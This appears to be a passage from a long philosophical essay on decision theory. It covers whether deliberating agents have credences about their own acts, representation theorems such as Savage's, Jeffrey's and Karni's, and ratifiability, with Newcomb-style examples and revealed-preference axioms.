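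Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that agents can have credences about their own acts while deliberating. He knows that he usually chooses drinks with caffeine, and even while choosing he remains confident that he will pick one. If control over an act removed his credence in it, he could be confident today about tomorrow's drink, have no credence at the moment of choice, and be confident again a moment later, with no evidence to explain the gap. Elliott credits this formulation to Alan Hájek. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rebuts arguments for the sceptical view from agency, betting and decision theory, as well as Levi's charge of vacuity. He also proposes several uses for credences about one's options.

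A sceptic can retreat to the claim that these credences exist but play no part in deliberation. Rabinowicz considers a version in which one part of the mind makes predictions and another makes choices without access to them. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the sceptical thesis and the best argument for it. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, think the disagreement is largely about terminology or the model in use. They are partly right, since Levi and Rabinowicz agree that ordinary bets can't measure a deliberator's credence in its own act. But Levi and Rabinowicz still disagree about whether that credence may influence the ranking, which an observer needs to know.

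Even if an agent has credences about its own acts, they may not be ordinary forecasts. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that the agent is free to believe what it wants about them. An observer who knows how often an agent has done something may therefore still not know how likely the agent now thinks it is to do it again.

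### If the sceptics are right

A deliberator without act credences can still have *conditional* probabilities, such as the probability that the book names Aleppo given that he goes there. Levi thinks expected utility theory should evaluate options using only these probabilities. For the man in Damascus, that gives Aleppo a value of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and Damascus a value of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. These are the evidential values V. They don't change as he deliberates, so he ranks Aleppo above Damascus throughout, and his preference no longer reverses.

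An observer isn't deliberating about the man's choice, so the sceptical arguments don't rule out the observer assigning it a probability. Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies of an AI system in the man's position, and 700 go to Aleppo. The developer can give Aleppo an act probability of 0.7, which makes the probability that the book names Aleppo 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. But the system itself has no such belief. A developer who used this figure to calculate the system's ranking would get 0.68 for Aleppo and 0.66 for Damascus, and would wrongly conclude that the system was nearly indifferent. The remaining problem is to keep the observer's probabilities separate from the agent's.

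Telling the agent what the observer predicts can also spoil the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) sets out the claim that we can't always predict what a free agent will do in a given state, even with full information about the agent and the state. In Death in Damascus, if the man is told that he will go to Aleppo with probability 0.9, and comes to believe it, he will prefer to stay in Damascus. A sceptic must say that the man can't believe the forecast while he is deliberating.

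That restriction is hard to maintain when the agent is well informed. Rabinowicz notes that conditional probabilities running in both directions can fix the unconditional ones. Suppose the man knows that the book names Aleppo for 90 per cent of those who go there and 10 per cent of those who don't, and that 90 per cent of those whose page names Aleppo go there, as do 10 per cent of the rest. If he applies all four figures to himself, his credence that he will go to Aleppo must be 0.5. Joyce's shooter is in the same position, since the statistics about the lesion commit her to an act credence of 0.28. To exclude act credences, the sceptic has to deny that these agents may apply such statistics to themselves while they deliberate, which seems a serious drawback.

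### Theorems that leave acts out

Savage's theorem assigns probabilities only to *events*, which are sets of states. Each state is compatible with every available act. For example, it can rain whether the agent takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. So no set of states is equivalent to the proposition that the agent takes the umbrella, and that proposition gets no probability.

Some philosophers use Savage's theorem to argue that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. They take the probabilities that the theorem yields to be the agent's credences. For the argument to cover all of the agent's credences, they must also assume that it has credences only about events. Elliott points out that this is false if the agent has credences about its acts, or about outcomes that depend on them, such as whether it will eat dinner tomorrow. The sceptics' thesis that no deliberator has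 such credences would support the assumption. Elliott rejects that thesis, so he concludes that Savage's probabilities describe at most part of what the agent believes.

Letting the states depend on the acts doesn't solve the problem. Duncan Luce and David Krantz proved a theorem in 1971 in which an act can exclude some states, as taking a plane excludes a car crash on the way. But an act still isn't a set of states if even one state is compatible both with doing it and with not doing it. If every state determined what the agent does, there would be no acts to compare within a state.

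We could extend Savage's probability function to cover acts, but Elliott observes that many extensions would fit the same preferences. Some of these differ on which propositions are more likely, and some break the laws of probability. So even from a complete set of Savage-style preferences, we couldn't infer whether an agent expected to do A or B.

### Ranking every proposition

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removes the division between acts, states and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that each is true, and propositions about its own acts are among them. Each proposition has a probability P and a *desirability* V, which for an act is its evidential value. If X and Y can't both be true, then

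V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Act credences enter the ranking here. For the man in Damascus, V(Aleppo) is 0.2 and V(Damascus) is 0.1. If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, the proposition that he goes to one or the other has a desirability of 0.1 + 0.1p, which gets closer to 0.2 as p increases.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which a ranking has this form. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the propositions it covers must always divide into finer ones. If two incompatible propositions A and B differ in rank, "A or B" must rank between them. The final axiom concerns a test of equal probability for incompatible propositions A and B that rank equally. The test uses a third proposition C, which is incompatible with both and differs from them in rank. If "A or C" and "B or C" rank equally, A and B are equally probable.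 The axiom requires the test to give the same answer for every such C.

But the ranking generally doesn't determine P and V. If one pair fits, so does every pair of the form

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d),

where ad − bc is positive, cV(X) + d is positive for every X with positive probability, and cV + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. P is unique only when desirability has no upper or lower bound, which forces c to be 0. V is then unique up to scale and zero point.

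The same looseness applies to the agent's credences about its own acts. Suppose an agent will do either A or B, and set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. Assume that no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less.

| | P(A) | P(B) | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Transformed description | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.86 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank all propositions the same way, but in one the agent expects to do B and in the other it expects to do A. The desirabilities also differ by more than a change of scale. A proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0 in both, but the step from B up to 0 is smaller than the step from 0 up to A in the original description and more than twice as large in the transformed one. The ranking therefore doesn't determine a unique utility function. Elliott notes that a closely related theorem of Richard Bradley's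 does make both the probability and utility functions unique.

He is more troubled by the data that Jeffrey's theory requires. Savage's agent ranks things it could in principle choose, while Jeffrey's ranks things it might want to be true. A person may prefer rain tomorrow to sunshine, but nobody can offer them that choice. Observers could see some choices between acts, but most of the ranking would have to come from what the agent reports. Someone who hoped to explain beliefs and desires through behaviour would instead be explaining them through another mental state.

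### Conditional preferences and acts that change the odds

Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) uses richer data, in which the agent ranks propositions under suppositions, both by how good they would be and by how likely they are. For example, the agent might compare how good X would be supposing C with how good Y would be supposing D. When the two rankings satisfy Joyce's axioms and fit together, they determine one set of probabilities and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. The resulting values are evidential if supposing an act means treating it as news, and causal if it means asking what the act would bring about.

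Joyce's framework can therefore represent an agent with act credences and causal preferences. But its probabilities are unique partly because it relies on the agent's direct reports of which propositions it thinks are more likely. An observer can't get most of these comparisons from the agent's choices. An observer can ask an agent to suppose that it will go to Aleppo and then compare the cities, but an agent that had really settled on Aleppo would no longer be choosing between them.

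The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni stay closer to observable choices. They study agents whose acts change the probabilities of events, and they don't require probabilities for the acts themselves.

Drèze, who began this work around 1961, considered an agent that can influence events without the observer seeing how. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a runner gets a prize for winning a race or for losing it. She would rather see the toss before the race, so that she knows whether to try to win or lose. Savage's agent lacks this preference because it can't affect the states. Drèze's axioms allow the preference, and imply that the agent values a gamble at the highest expected utility it can reach by choosing among the probabilities available to it.

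Her influence on the result also helps to separate beliefs from utilities. Suppose that the runner wins with probability 0.8 if she tries and 0.5 if she doesn't, that trying costs her nothing, and that each unit of prize is worth 1 to her if she wins and 2 if she loses. Choices reveal only the products of probability and utility. For gambles that mainly reward winning, the weights on the two results are 0.8 and 0.4. For gambles that mainly reward losing, they are 0.5 and 1. Either pair alone is compatible with many combinations of belief and utility. But if a prize unit is worth w after a win and l after a loss, the probabilities must add up to 1 in both cases:

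0.8/w + 0.4/l = 1

0.5/w + 1/l = 1.

The only solution is w = 1 and l = 2. As the number of states grows beyond two, the agent needs more ways to shift the odds. If the agent can't influence the odds at all, the observer has one equation and two unknowns.

In Karni's 2006 theorem, the agent chooses an action paired with a bet on the action's effects. Someone might choose an exercise programme together with an insurance policy that pays out after a heart attack. If the choices satisfy Karni's axioms, they determine the probability of each effect given each action, and a utility function for money and effects that is unique up to scale and zero point. In 1977, Spohn had compared deriving a whole family of conditional probabilities from preferences to "pulling an elephant out of the hat". Karni derives them by letting the observer vary the bet while the action stays the same.

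| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Probability for its acts? | Can choices supply the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Acts assigning outcomes to states | No | Yes, except for acts nobody could perform |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | All propositions | Yes, but usually not a unique one | Only a small part; the rest are reports |
| Joyce | Propositions under suppositions, by value and by likelihood | Yes | Mostly reports |
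| Drèze | Gambles, including when their results become known | No | Yes |
| Karni | Pairs of an action and a bet | No | Yes, if the observer can offer enough pairs |

Karni's method is harder to apply when an act is only evidence about an event. Suppose we offer the man in Damascus a choice between two equal small bets, one that the book names Aleppo and one that it names Damascus. If Aleppo is the only city he can go to, he is sure he will go there, and he prefers the bet on Aleppo because it wins with probability 0.9. Now let him choose the city as well, when his act credence in Aleppo is 0.2. The probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.26, so if he ranks pairs of city and bet by causal expected utility, he prefers going to Aleppo with the bet on Damascus to going there with the bet on Aleppo. Adding other pairs to the menu has reversed his preference between these two, and no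 single ranking of the kind that Karni's theorem requires can describe both choices.

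## What does ratifiability require of a choice?

When an agent's ranking of its acts shifts with its act credences, we need a rule for which ranking should govern the choice. Richard Jeffrey proposed using the ranking the agent will have once it has decided. An act is *ratifiable* if the agent, on learning that it will perform the act, would still rank it at least as high as every alternative. Going to Aleppo fails this test when Death's book is reliable, because a man who is certain he will go there would rather stay in Damascus.

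### Why Jeffrey proposed the test

In Jeffrey's 1965 theory, agents maximise V, the value of an act as news, and causes play no role. Newcomb's problem convinced him that this can go wrong, since taking only the opaque box is excellent news but does nothing to put money in the box. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he tried to repair the theory, still without using causes, by replacing the rule "maximise V" with "make ratifiable decisions". Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's summary: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

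Jeffrey's own version of the test separates deciding on an act from performing it. He applied it to two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve 4 years each, and if both stay silent, they serve 1 year each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10 years. One prisoner thinks the other will very probably do whatever he does, so V is about −1 for staying silent and about −4 for confessing.

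Now suppose this prisoner has decided to confess. His decision is already strong evidence that the other prisoner will confess, and Jeffrey assumes that carrying it out would provide no further evidence. The prisoner therefore expects about 4 years if he confesses and 10 if he doesn't, so the decision is ratifiable. A decision to stay silent is not ratifiable, because it is evidence that the other prisoner will stay silent too, in which case this prisoner would go free by confessing.

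The test fails in a variant found by Bas van Fraassen, where whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would stop the other too. If a prisoner decides to confess but ends up silent, that is evidence that the other has also ended up silent. A prisoner who has decided to confess therefore expects 1 year in prison from silence and 4 from confessing, so the test rejects confessing and approves silence, the result Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

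Sobel finds the variant implausible but possible, and he thinks its possibility is enough to refute the rule. Jeffrey retreated too, reporting in a later chapter (*Decision*) that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". He also doubts that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. He compares it to the situation of a smoker who believes that one gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. In his view, she is finding out how her mind is already made up more than she is making it up.

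### An exact definition

Skyrms makes the test precise by allowing causal judgements back in. He assumes that there are finitely many acts and states, that the acts don't influence the states, and that an act and a state together fix the payoff. The *conditional causal utility* of B given A is then

U(B|A) = sum over states K of P(K given A) × u(outcome of B in K).

An act A is ratifiable exactly when U(A|A) is at least U(B|A) for every alternative B.

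When an agent learns that it will do A, its probabilities for the states change. It then evaluates B by what B would bring about under those new probabilities, without treating B as further evidence about the states. This resolves van Fraassen's variant, because a prisoner who learns that he will confess expects the other to confess, and so compares 4 years for confessing with 10 for staying silent.

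When B is A itself, the formula is the one for evidential value, so

V(A) = U(A|A).

The test therefore uses the evidential value of the act being tested but not of its alternatives. If it compared V(A) with V(B), it would be the same as evidential decision theory.

Applied to the examples from earlier sections, with the book in Damascus right 90 per cent of the time, the definition gives these results:

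| Problem | Act the agent learns it will do | Value of that act | Value of the other act | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Nice Demon | Act 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Nice Demon | Act 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus | 0.1 | 1.8 | No |

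The result for Death in Damascus depends on the book's accuracy. If the book were right no more than two thirds of the time, a man certain of going to Aleppo would have no reason to stay in Damascus, so Aleppo would be ratifiable.

The definition of ratifiability doesn't use act credences, the agent's probabilities for its own acts. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, points out that the test needs only a probability distribution over the states for each act, which he finds more reasonable than assigning probabilities to acts. Someone who agrees with Levi that a deliberating agent has no useful act credences can still use the test. An observer can also work out which acts are ratifiable from a proposed utility function and the predictor's accuracy, without knowing what the agent expected to do.

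### What follows from choosing a ratifiable act

Skyrms proves that an agent that pursues a ratifiable act A will not regret it at the moment of choice, under three assumptions. The first is that deliberation ends with the agent certain that it will do A. The second is that the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously, if at all. The third is that A is ratifiable throughout some final stretch of the deliberation, however short. Under these assumptions, A has the highest causal expected utility when the agent chooses it.

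The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some B has a higher U than A at the end. The agent is certain of A at that point, so learning A would tell it nothing, and U(B|A) must also exceed U(A|A). Because these quantities change continuously, U(B|A) must already have exceeded U(A|A) slightly earlier. But then A was not ratifiable during the final stretch, which contradicts the assumption.

The end of deliberation matters because an act that is ratifiable at the start may stop being ratifiable if the agent revises its opinion of the predictor while deliberating. This can't happen when the conditional probabilities stay fixed, as they do in the table.

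The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has picked the best of its ratifiable acts. Against the Nice Demon, an agent that settles on Act 1 gets 1, but it would have got 2 by settling on Act 2 from the start. V is 2 for Act 2 and 1 for Act 1 until the agent becomes certain of Act 1, at which point U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. Skyrms uses this case to show that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation can bring V and U into agreement from every starting point.

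### Knowing that one will maximise

Skyrms's other result, the *ratifiability lemma*, concerns an agent that is about to learn something. The agent knows that it will update on what it learns and then choose an act with the highest U. It also knows which act it would choose after each of the finitely many possible findings, even when two acts tie. Such an agent knows that it will choose an act that is ratifiable now, before it learns anything.

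The walker with the umbrella illustrates the lemma. Suppose she is about to read a forecast and thinks a clear day, showers and a storm equally likely to be announced. Her probability of rain would then be 5, 40 or 90 per cent, respectively. As before, taking the umbrella is worth 0.8, and leaving it is worth the probability of no rain. She will leave it if the forecast is clear and take it otherwise. If she learned now that she would take it, she could infer that the forecast would be for showers or a storm, and her probability of rain would be 65 per cent. Taking the umbrella would still be better, at 0.8 against 0.35 for leaving it. This must be so, because an act that is best after each of two findings is also best for someone who knows only that one of the two will occur.

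Skyrms notes that the lemma also covers an agent that only thinks, without outside input, if thinking produces new information.

In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so an agent that meets the assumptions must already be certain that it will take both. When the Mean Demon penalises whichever act it predicts, neither act is ratifiable, so no agent can meet the assumptions. Skyrms then drops the assumption that the agent knows how it would break a tie. Without it, an agent that expects to learn nothing relevant can know that it will maximise, but only if its credence in Act 1 is exactly 2/3, where the two acts tie. An agent that will maximise but doesn't know that it will can have any credence in Act 1.

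### The link to equilibrium in games

The lemma also explains a 1987 result by the game theorist Robert Aumann. He argued that if players have common knowledge that they are all rational, they will be in a *correlated equilibrium*. This means that if each player privately learned only which act she was going to do, she would have no reason to do anything different. Skyrms observes that this is ratifiability, with the other players' acts as the states, although Aumann did not name the condition and was not drawing on the philosophers' work.

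Suppose two drivers approach a crossing with traffic lights. For each of them, driving through alone is worth 2, waiting while the other goes is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. The lights show green to one and red to the other, and each driver sees only her own signal. A driver who learns that she will go can infer that her light is green and the other driver will wait, so going is worth 2 and waiting 0. A driver who learns that she will wait can infer that the other will go, so waiting is worth 1 and going −10. Both acts are therefore ratifiable. An observer who can't see the lights would see the same driver sometimes go and sometimes wait at the same crossing, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

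If the players have the same initial probabilities, the correlation is objective, as it is with the lights. If they also know in advance what they will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's act is a best reply to the others' acts.

*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper, 1986) gives a game in which the ratifiable choice is not the one with the highest evidential value. In each pair of numbers, your payoff comes first and your opponent's second.

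| | Opponent plays B1 | Opponent plays B2 |
|---|---|---|
| You play A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| You play A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

If you are sure your opponent will make the best reply to whatever you do, A1 has an evidential value of 3 and A2 only 2. But if you learned you would play A1, you would expect B1, and A2 would then be worth 10 to you. Only A2 is ratifiable, and A2 with B2 is also the game-theoretic solution.

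### Filter or by-product

*Ratificationism* is the view that rational choices are ratifiable ones. In its simplest form, it says that an agent may choose any ratifiable act and no other. The agent could then choose either act against the Nice Demon, even though one pays twice as much as the other.

Some ratificationists therefore add a rule for choosing among the acts that pass. Harper's rule picks the act with the highest current U. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* describes another rule, which picks the act with the highest V, its utility conditional on being chosen. Against the Nice Demon, the highest-V rule always selects Act 2. Harper's rule selects Act 1 if the agent's credence in Act 1 is above 2/3 and Act 2 if it is below. If an observer knew that an agent used the highest-V rule and saw it choose Act 2, the observer could infer that the agent valued Act 2's prize at least as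 much as Act 1's. Under Harper's rule, the agent could instead have chosen Act 2 because of how likely it thought it was to choose each act.

But choosing by highest V can also be a mistake. In Sobel's example, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes that whenever there is popcorn, a message flashes on the screen too briefly for him to notice and makes him go and buy some. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there was popcorn. He would be delighted to find some and very annoyed to walk to an empty stall. Since he is nearly sure that there is none, he should plainly stay in his seat.

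Sobel uses the case against Jeffrey's version of the test, on which staying fails. If the man had decided to stay and then found himself going anyway, he would take this as a sign that there was popcorn. On Skyrms's definition, both going and staying pass. Under the rule of highest V, the man then goes for popcorn that he is nearly sure is not there, because going would be such good news. Under Harper's rule, he stays. The rule of highest V gives the more attractive answer against the Nice Demon, but here it brings back the mistake that ratifiability was meant to correct.

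Skyrms treats ratifiability as a by-product of good deliberation rather than a filter on acts. He says that once we have separated acts from states, the simplest guide to what is worth choosing is the highest U. An agent that becomes certain of A, and finds that A still has the highest U, has by definition settled on a ratifiable act. An agent that never becomes certain of any act hasn't broken a rule.

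### When randomizing helps

When no ordinary act is ratifiable, a *mixed act* may be. In a mixed act, the agent lets a chance device select among the ordinary acts. Harper applies this to Death in Damascus, assuming that Death can predict which mixture the man will choose but not the device's result.

Suppose that the payoffs are the same as above, that the man sets a device to send him to Aleppo with probability m, and that this choice makes the probability that the book names Aleppo equal to 0.1 + 0.8m. At m = 17/24 both cities are worth 2/3 to him, so he has no reason to override the device, and the mixture is ratifiable. At any other setting one city is better, and he would rather go straight there. The two cities also tied at an act credence of 17/24, but here 17/24 is the device's setting, not his credence about what he will do.

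This would help an observer. If survival is worth a in Aleppo and d in Damascus, and death is worth 0 in both, the ratifiable setting satisfies

a/d = (0.1 + 0.8m) / (0.9 − 0.8m).

A setting of 17/24 gives the true ratio, 2. An observer who knew the book's accuracy and that the man chose ratifiably could infer his relative utilities from the device's setting, but would learn very little from where the man ended up on a single day.

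Halpern proves that at least one act, mixed or ordinary, is ratifiable if two conditions hold. First, randomizing must have no effect of its own, so that the outcome of a mixture is a lottery over the outcomes of the acts in it. Second, randomizing must provide no evidence of its own, so that the probabilities of the states given a mixture are the weighted average of their probabilities given each act. The proof resembles John Nash's proof that games have equilibria. It matches each mixture with its best replies, the mixtures that would be best for an agent that had learned it would choose the original mixture. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one mixture is among its own best replies, which makes it ratifiable.

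Either condition can fail. Given a setting of 17/24, the mixture is worth exactly as much to the man as going straight to either city. If using the device has even a slight downside for him, he would do better to skip it, and then no act is ratifiable.

To show how the evidence condition can fail, Halpern describes a predictor that puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to take. Choosing each box with equal probability is ratifiable here. But if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees that the agent will randomize, an agent that learns it will randomize would rather take the red box for certain. An agent that learns it will take the red box would rather take the blue one.

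Skyrms adds that a predictor might foresee the outcome of the randomization itself. A predictor with a copy of a computer program and the seed for its random numbers could do this easily.

### No ratifiable option

Critics of requiring ratifiability start from cases where no act is ratifiable, because the requirement then leaves the agent with no permissible choice. Harper replies that cases with no ratifiable act, even a mixed (randomized) one, are "genuinely pathological", and he is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. Halpern disagrees. Randomizing takes mental effort, so it is quite normal for it to reduce an agent's utility slightly, and a slight reduction is enough to leave the agent without a ratifiable act.

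Schwarz responds by widening the set of options. His example has a black box and a white box, and the agent may open one. If a nearly perfect predictor foresaw black, it put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black. If it foresaw white, it put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white. Neither choice is ratifiable. Evidential decision theory recommends the black box, because $2 is more than $1. But an agent reaching for the black box is almost certain that the white one holds $1,000,000, and it knows that its choice can't change this. Schwarz thinks that taking the black box is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

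Schwarz argues that deliberation produces a state of mind, not a movement of the hand, so our options are really states of decision. States of indecision are then options too, and they behave like mixed acts. His example has one ratifiable state, in which the agent leans towards the white box with a probability of about 0.999. With a perfect predictor, that state is worth about $999, far more than either firm decision. He admits he isn't entirely convinced, since someone might punish indecision or an agent might dislike it.

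### A poor option that passes

Sometimes an act is ratifiable only because everything about it is bad. Harper discusses an example from Skyrms in which an agent facing a very good predictor picks one of three shells and keeps whatever is under it.

| Prediction | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | nothing | nothing |
| Shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
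| Shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable option among the ordinary acts. An agent that learned it would pick shell 2 would prefer shell 3, and vice versa. So an agent that follows the filter and can't randomize picks shell 1 and almost certainly gets 10 cents, while agents that pick shell 2 or shell 3 almost certainly get $10 or $20. Shell 1 has the highest U only if the agent is already more than 99.86 per cent sure that the predictor foresaw that choice.

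Harper replies that a good mixed act is available. If the agent picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, each is worth about $73 to it, and the mixture is ratifiable. This answers the objection only when the agent can randomize without penalty and doing so provides no evidence of its own. In other cases, requiring ratifiability still leads the agent to take the 10 cents, which is a good reason not to treat ratifiability as a requirement of rationality.

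### Egan's cases

Andy Egan's story of Mary and her rival raises a different problem for ratifiability. Most people who consider it think Mary clearly shouldn't shoot. Not shooting is unratifiable, because once Mary is sure she won't shoot, she prefers to shoot. Shooting is unratifiable too, so the test can't explain why one act seems so much better than the other. Egan considered a rule that forbids unratifiable acts whenever a ratifiable one is available, and rejected it. Letting Mary toss a coin wouldn't explain the judgement either, since people who think she clearly shouldn't shoot don't think she should leave it to chance.

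Defenders of causal decision theory question either the judgement about Egan's cases or whether that judgement is about acts. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if the theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. Bales (2020) argues that, on a popular view of what intentions are, Egan's objection fails if decision theory evaluates intentions rather than acts.

Halpern sides with Joyce, who thinks an agent should choose the best act by the standards of causal decision theory even if it will regret the choice. On their view, a rational agent can make an unratifiable choice, so an observer can't reject a utility function just because it would make the agent's choice unratifiable.

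## Which axioms survive when the choice must be ratifiable?

Even if Halpern and Joyce are right that a rational agent can make an unratifiable choice, some agents may choose only ratifiable acts. An observer can record what such an agent picks from many menus and check whether the choices satisfy alpha, Expansion and WARP. Economists have worked out which of these axioms hold for people whose tastes depend on their expectations. Under two conditions, the economists' theorems also apply to agents that face predictors.

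### Personal equilibrium and ratifiability

As before, v(y|x) is the value of y to a person who expected x. Option x is a *personal equilibrium* on a menu if

v(x|x) ≥ v(y|x) for every y on the menu.

The condition v(x|x) ≥ v(y|x) has the same form as the test for a ratifiable act, U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A). In both, the agent assumes it will choose a particular option, ranks the whole menu on that assumption, and checks that no other option ranks higher. Skyrms describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. The two conditions differ only in why the ranking depends on the assumed choice. In U(B|A) the assumption changes the agent's beliefs about the states, and in v(y|x) it changes the agent's tastes.

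Several options on one menu can be ratifiable. *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices* (Freeman, 2016) compares three rules for which of these the agent may choose. Since V(A) = U(A|A), each rule has a counterpart for an agent facing a predictor.

| Rule for expectation-dependent tastes | What the agent may choose | Counterpart with a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Personal equilibrium | Any option that passes the test | Any ratifiable act |
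| Preferred personal equilibrium | Of the options that pass, those worth most when expected | The ratifiable acts with the highest V |
| Choice-acclimating personal equilibrium | The options worth most when expected, whether or not they pass | The acts with the highest V, as in evidential decision theory |

The preferred version suits a person who chooses the best plan among those she would actually carry out. The choice-acclimating version suits a person who commits herself when she forms the expectation, for example by buying a ticket she can't return, so she doesn't have to worry about changing her mind later.

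The economists proved their theorems for tastes. The right-hand column and every application of the theorems to predictors below are derived from the definitions and are not results from their papers.

### Why expectations need a rule

Freeman proves that if we put no restrictions on the agent's expectations, we can explain any choices. Suppose each option is worth 1 to an agent that expected to choose it and 0 to an agent that expected to choose something else. If we assume that the agent expected to choose whatever it chose from each menu, then every choice maximizes its utility given its expectation, however erratic the choices look. This works because the observer can pick a new expectation for each menu, so the theory has a free parameter for every observed choice.

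The three rules remove this freedom by tying the expectation to the choice. They do not restrict v, so any implications they have for behaviour come from this link.

### Choosing any equilibrium

In *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) worked out what the first rule implies for choices without uncertainty. As Freeman presents their theorem, an agent's choices are the personal equilibria of some v exactly when they come from a complete relation, which need not be transitive.

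To prove this, say that x *withstands* y if v(x|x) ≥ v(y|x), so that someone who expected x would not switch to y. An option is a personal equilibrium exactly when it withstands everything else on the menu, so the comparisons between pairs determine the choices from every larger menu. Conversely, given any complete relation, set v(x|x) = 1 for every x. For every other y, set v(y|x) to 0 if x stands in the relation to y and to 2 if it doesn't. The personal equilibria are then exactly the options that the relation selects.

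Alpha and Expansion therefore both hold. Removing other options from a menu leaves x with fewer to withstand, so x remains ratifiable. If x withstands everything on each of two menus, it withstands everything on their union. Sen showed that alpha and Expansion together characterise choice by a complete relation, so an observer who finds that both hold has no further conditions to test. WARP can fail, because x may withstand y and y may withstand z while x does not withstand z.

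The theorem concerns the full set of options the agent may choose from each menu. An observer who sees only one choice from each menu learns much less. If every option is worth 1 when the agent expects to choose it and 0 otherwise, then every option on every menu is a personal equilibrium, and any series of single choices is consistent with the rule. To test the rule, the observer needs either repeated choices that reveal all the equilibria or an account of how the agent selects among them.

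An example from Kőszegi and Rabin, rescaled here, shows how wide the range of equilibria can be. A pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper apart from any feeling of gain or loss. She also counts gains at face value and losses at three times face value. If she expected not to buy, buying gives her shoes worth 100 plus a gain of 100, minus the price p and a loss of 3p, so she buys only if the price is below $50. If she expected to buy at price p, buying is worth 100 − p. Going home is worth p − 300, because she feels the missing shoes as a loss and the money she kept as a gain, so she buys at any price up to $200. Between $50 and $200, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria, so one shopper might pay $190 while another with the same tastes refuses to pay $60. Under preferred personal equilibrium, the shopper buys when the price is below $100, and her choices reveal what the shoes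 are worth to her.

### Choosing the best equilibrium

The preferred version is thus more informative about utilities in this case, but it obeys fewer of the standard axioms. Consider an agent facing a perfect predictor, with three possible acts and fixed payoffs:

| Act the predictor foresaw | X pays | Y pays | Z pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only two acts are available, the predictor foresees one of those two, and the payoffs don't change. Because the predictor is perfect, an agent that learns it will do X is certain that the first row applies, so it values X at 3, Y at 0 and Z at 4. The evidential values V are on the diagonal, with 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z.

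| Menu | Ratifiable acts | Ratifiable act with the highest V |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X and Y | X |
| Y, Z | Y and Z | Y |
| X, Z | Z | Z |
| X, Y, Z | Y and Z | Y |

An agent that takes the ratifiable act with the highest V chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, a cycle that no ranking can fit. It chooses Y when all three acts are available but rejects Y when only X and Y are, so its choices violate alpha as well as WARP. Throughout, the agent cares only about the payoffs in the table, which do not change.

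Act Z causes the problem even though the agent never chooses it from the full menu. An agent that had settled on X would gain 1 by switching to Z, so X is not ratifiable while Z is available. If Z is removed, X becomes ratifiable again and has the highest V.

The middle column gives the choices of an agent that may take any ratifiable act. They follow the same pattern as the choices of Schenone's traveller, with Z replacing Amsterdam, X replacing Brussels and Y replacing Korea. They satisfy Alpha and Expansion but violate WARP. An evidential decision theorist ignores ratifiability and maximises V, so it takes X whenever X is available and Y otherwise, which fits a single ranking.

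Freeman's main theorem identifies exactly which choices the preferred version allows. A record fits it when, and only when, it satisfies three axioms.

The first axiom that survives is Expansion. If x is the best equilibrium on each of two menus, it is also an equilibrium on their union, and no equilibrium on the union can be worth more.

The second, *Weak WARP*, is easiest to state without ties. Suppose the agent chooses x when only x and y are available, and also chooses x from some large menu that includes y. Then it never chooses y from a menu that includes both and contains only options from the large menu. When the agent expects to choose x, it prefers nothing on the large menu to x, so x is an equilibrium on every such menu. If the agent chose y from one of these menus, y would be an equilibrium there and also in the pair. But the agent chose x from the pair, so x when expected must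 be worth more than y when expected, and the agent would have chosen x from that menu too.

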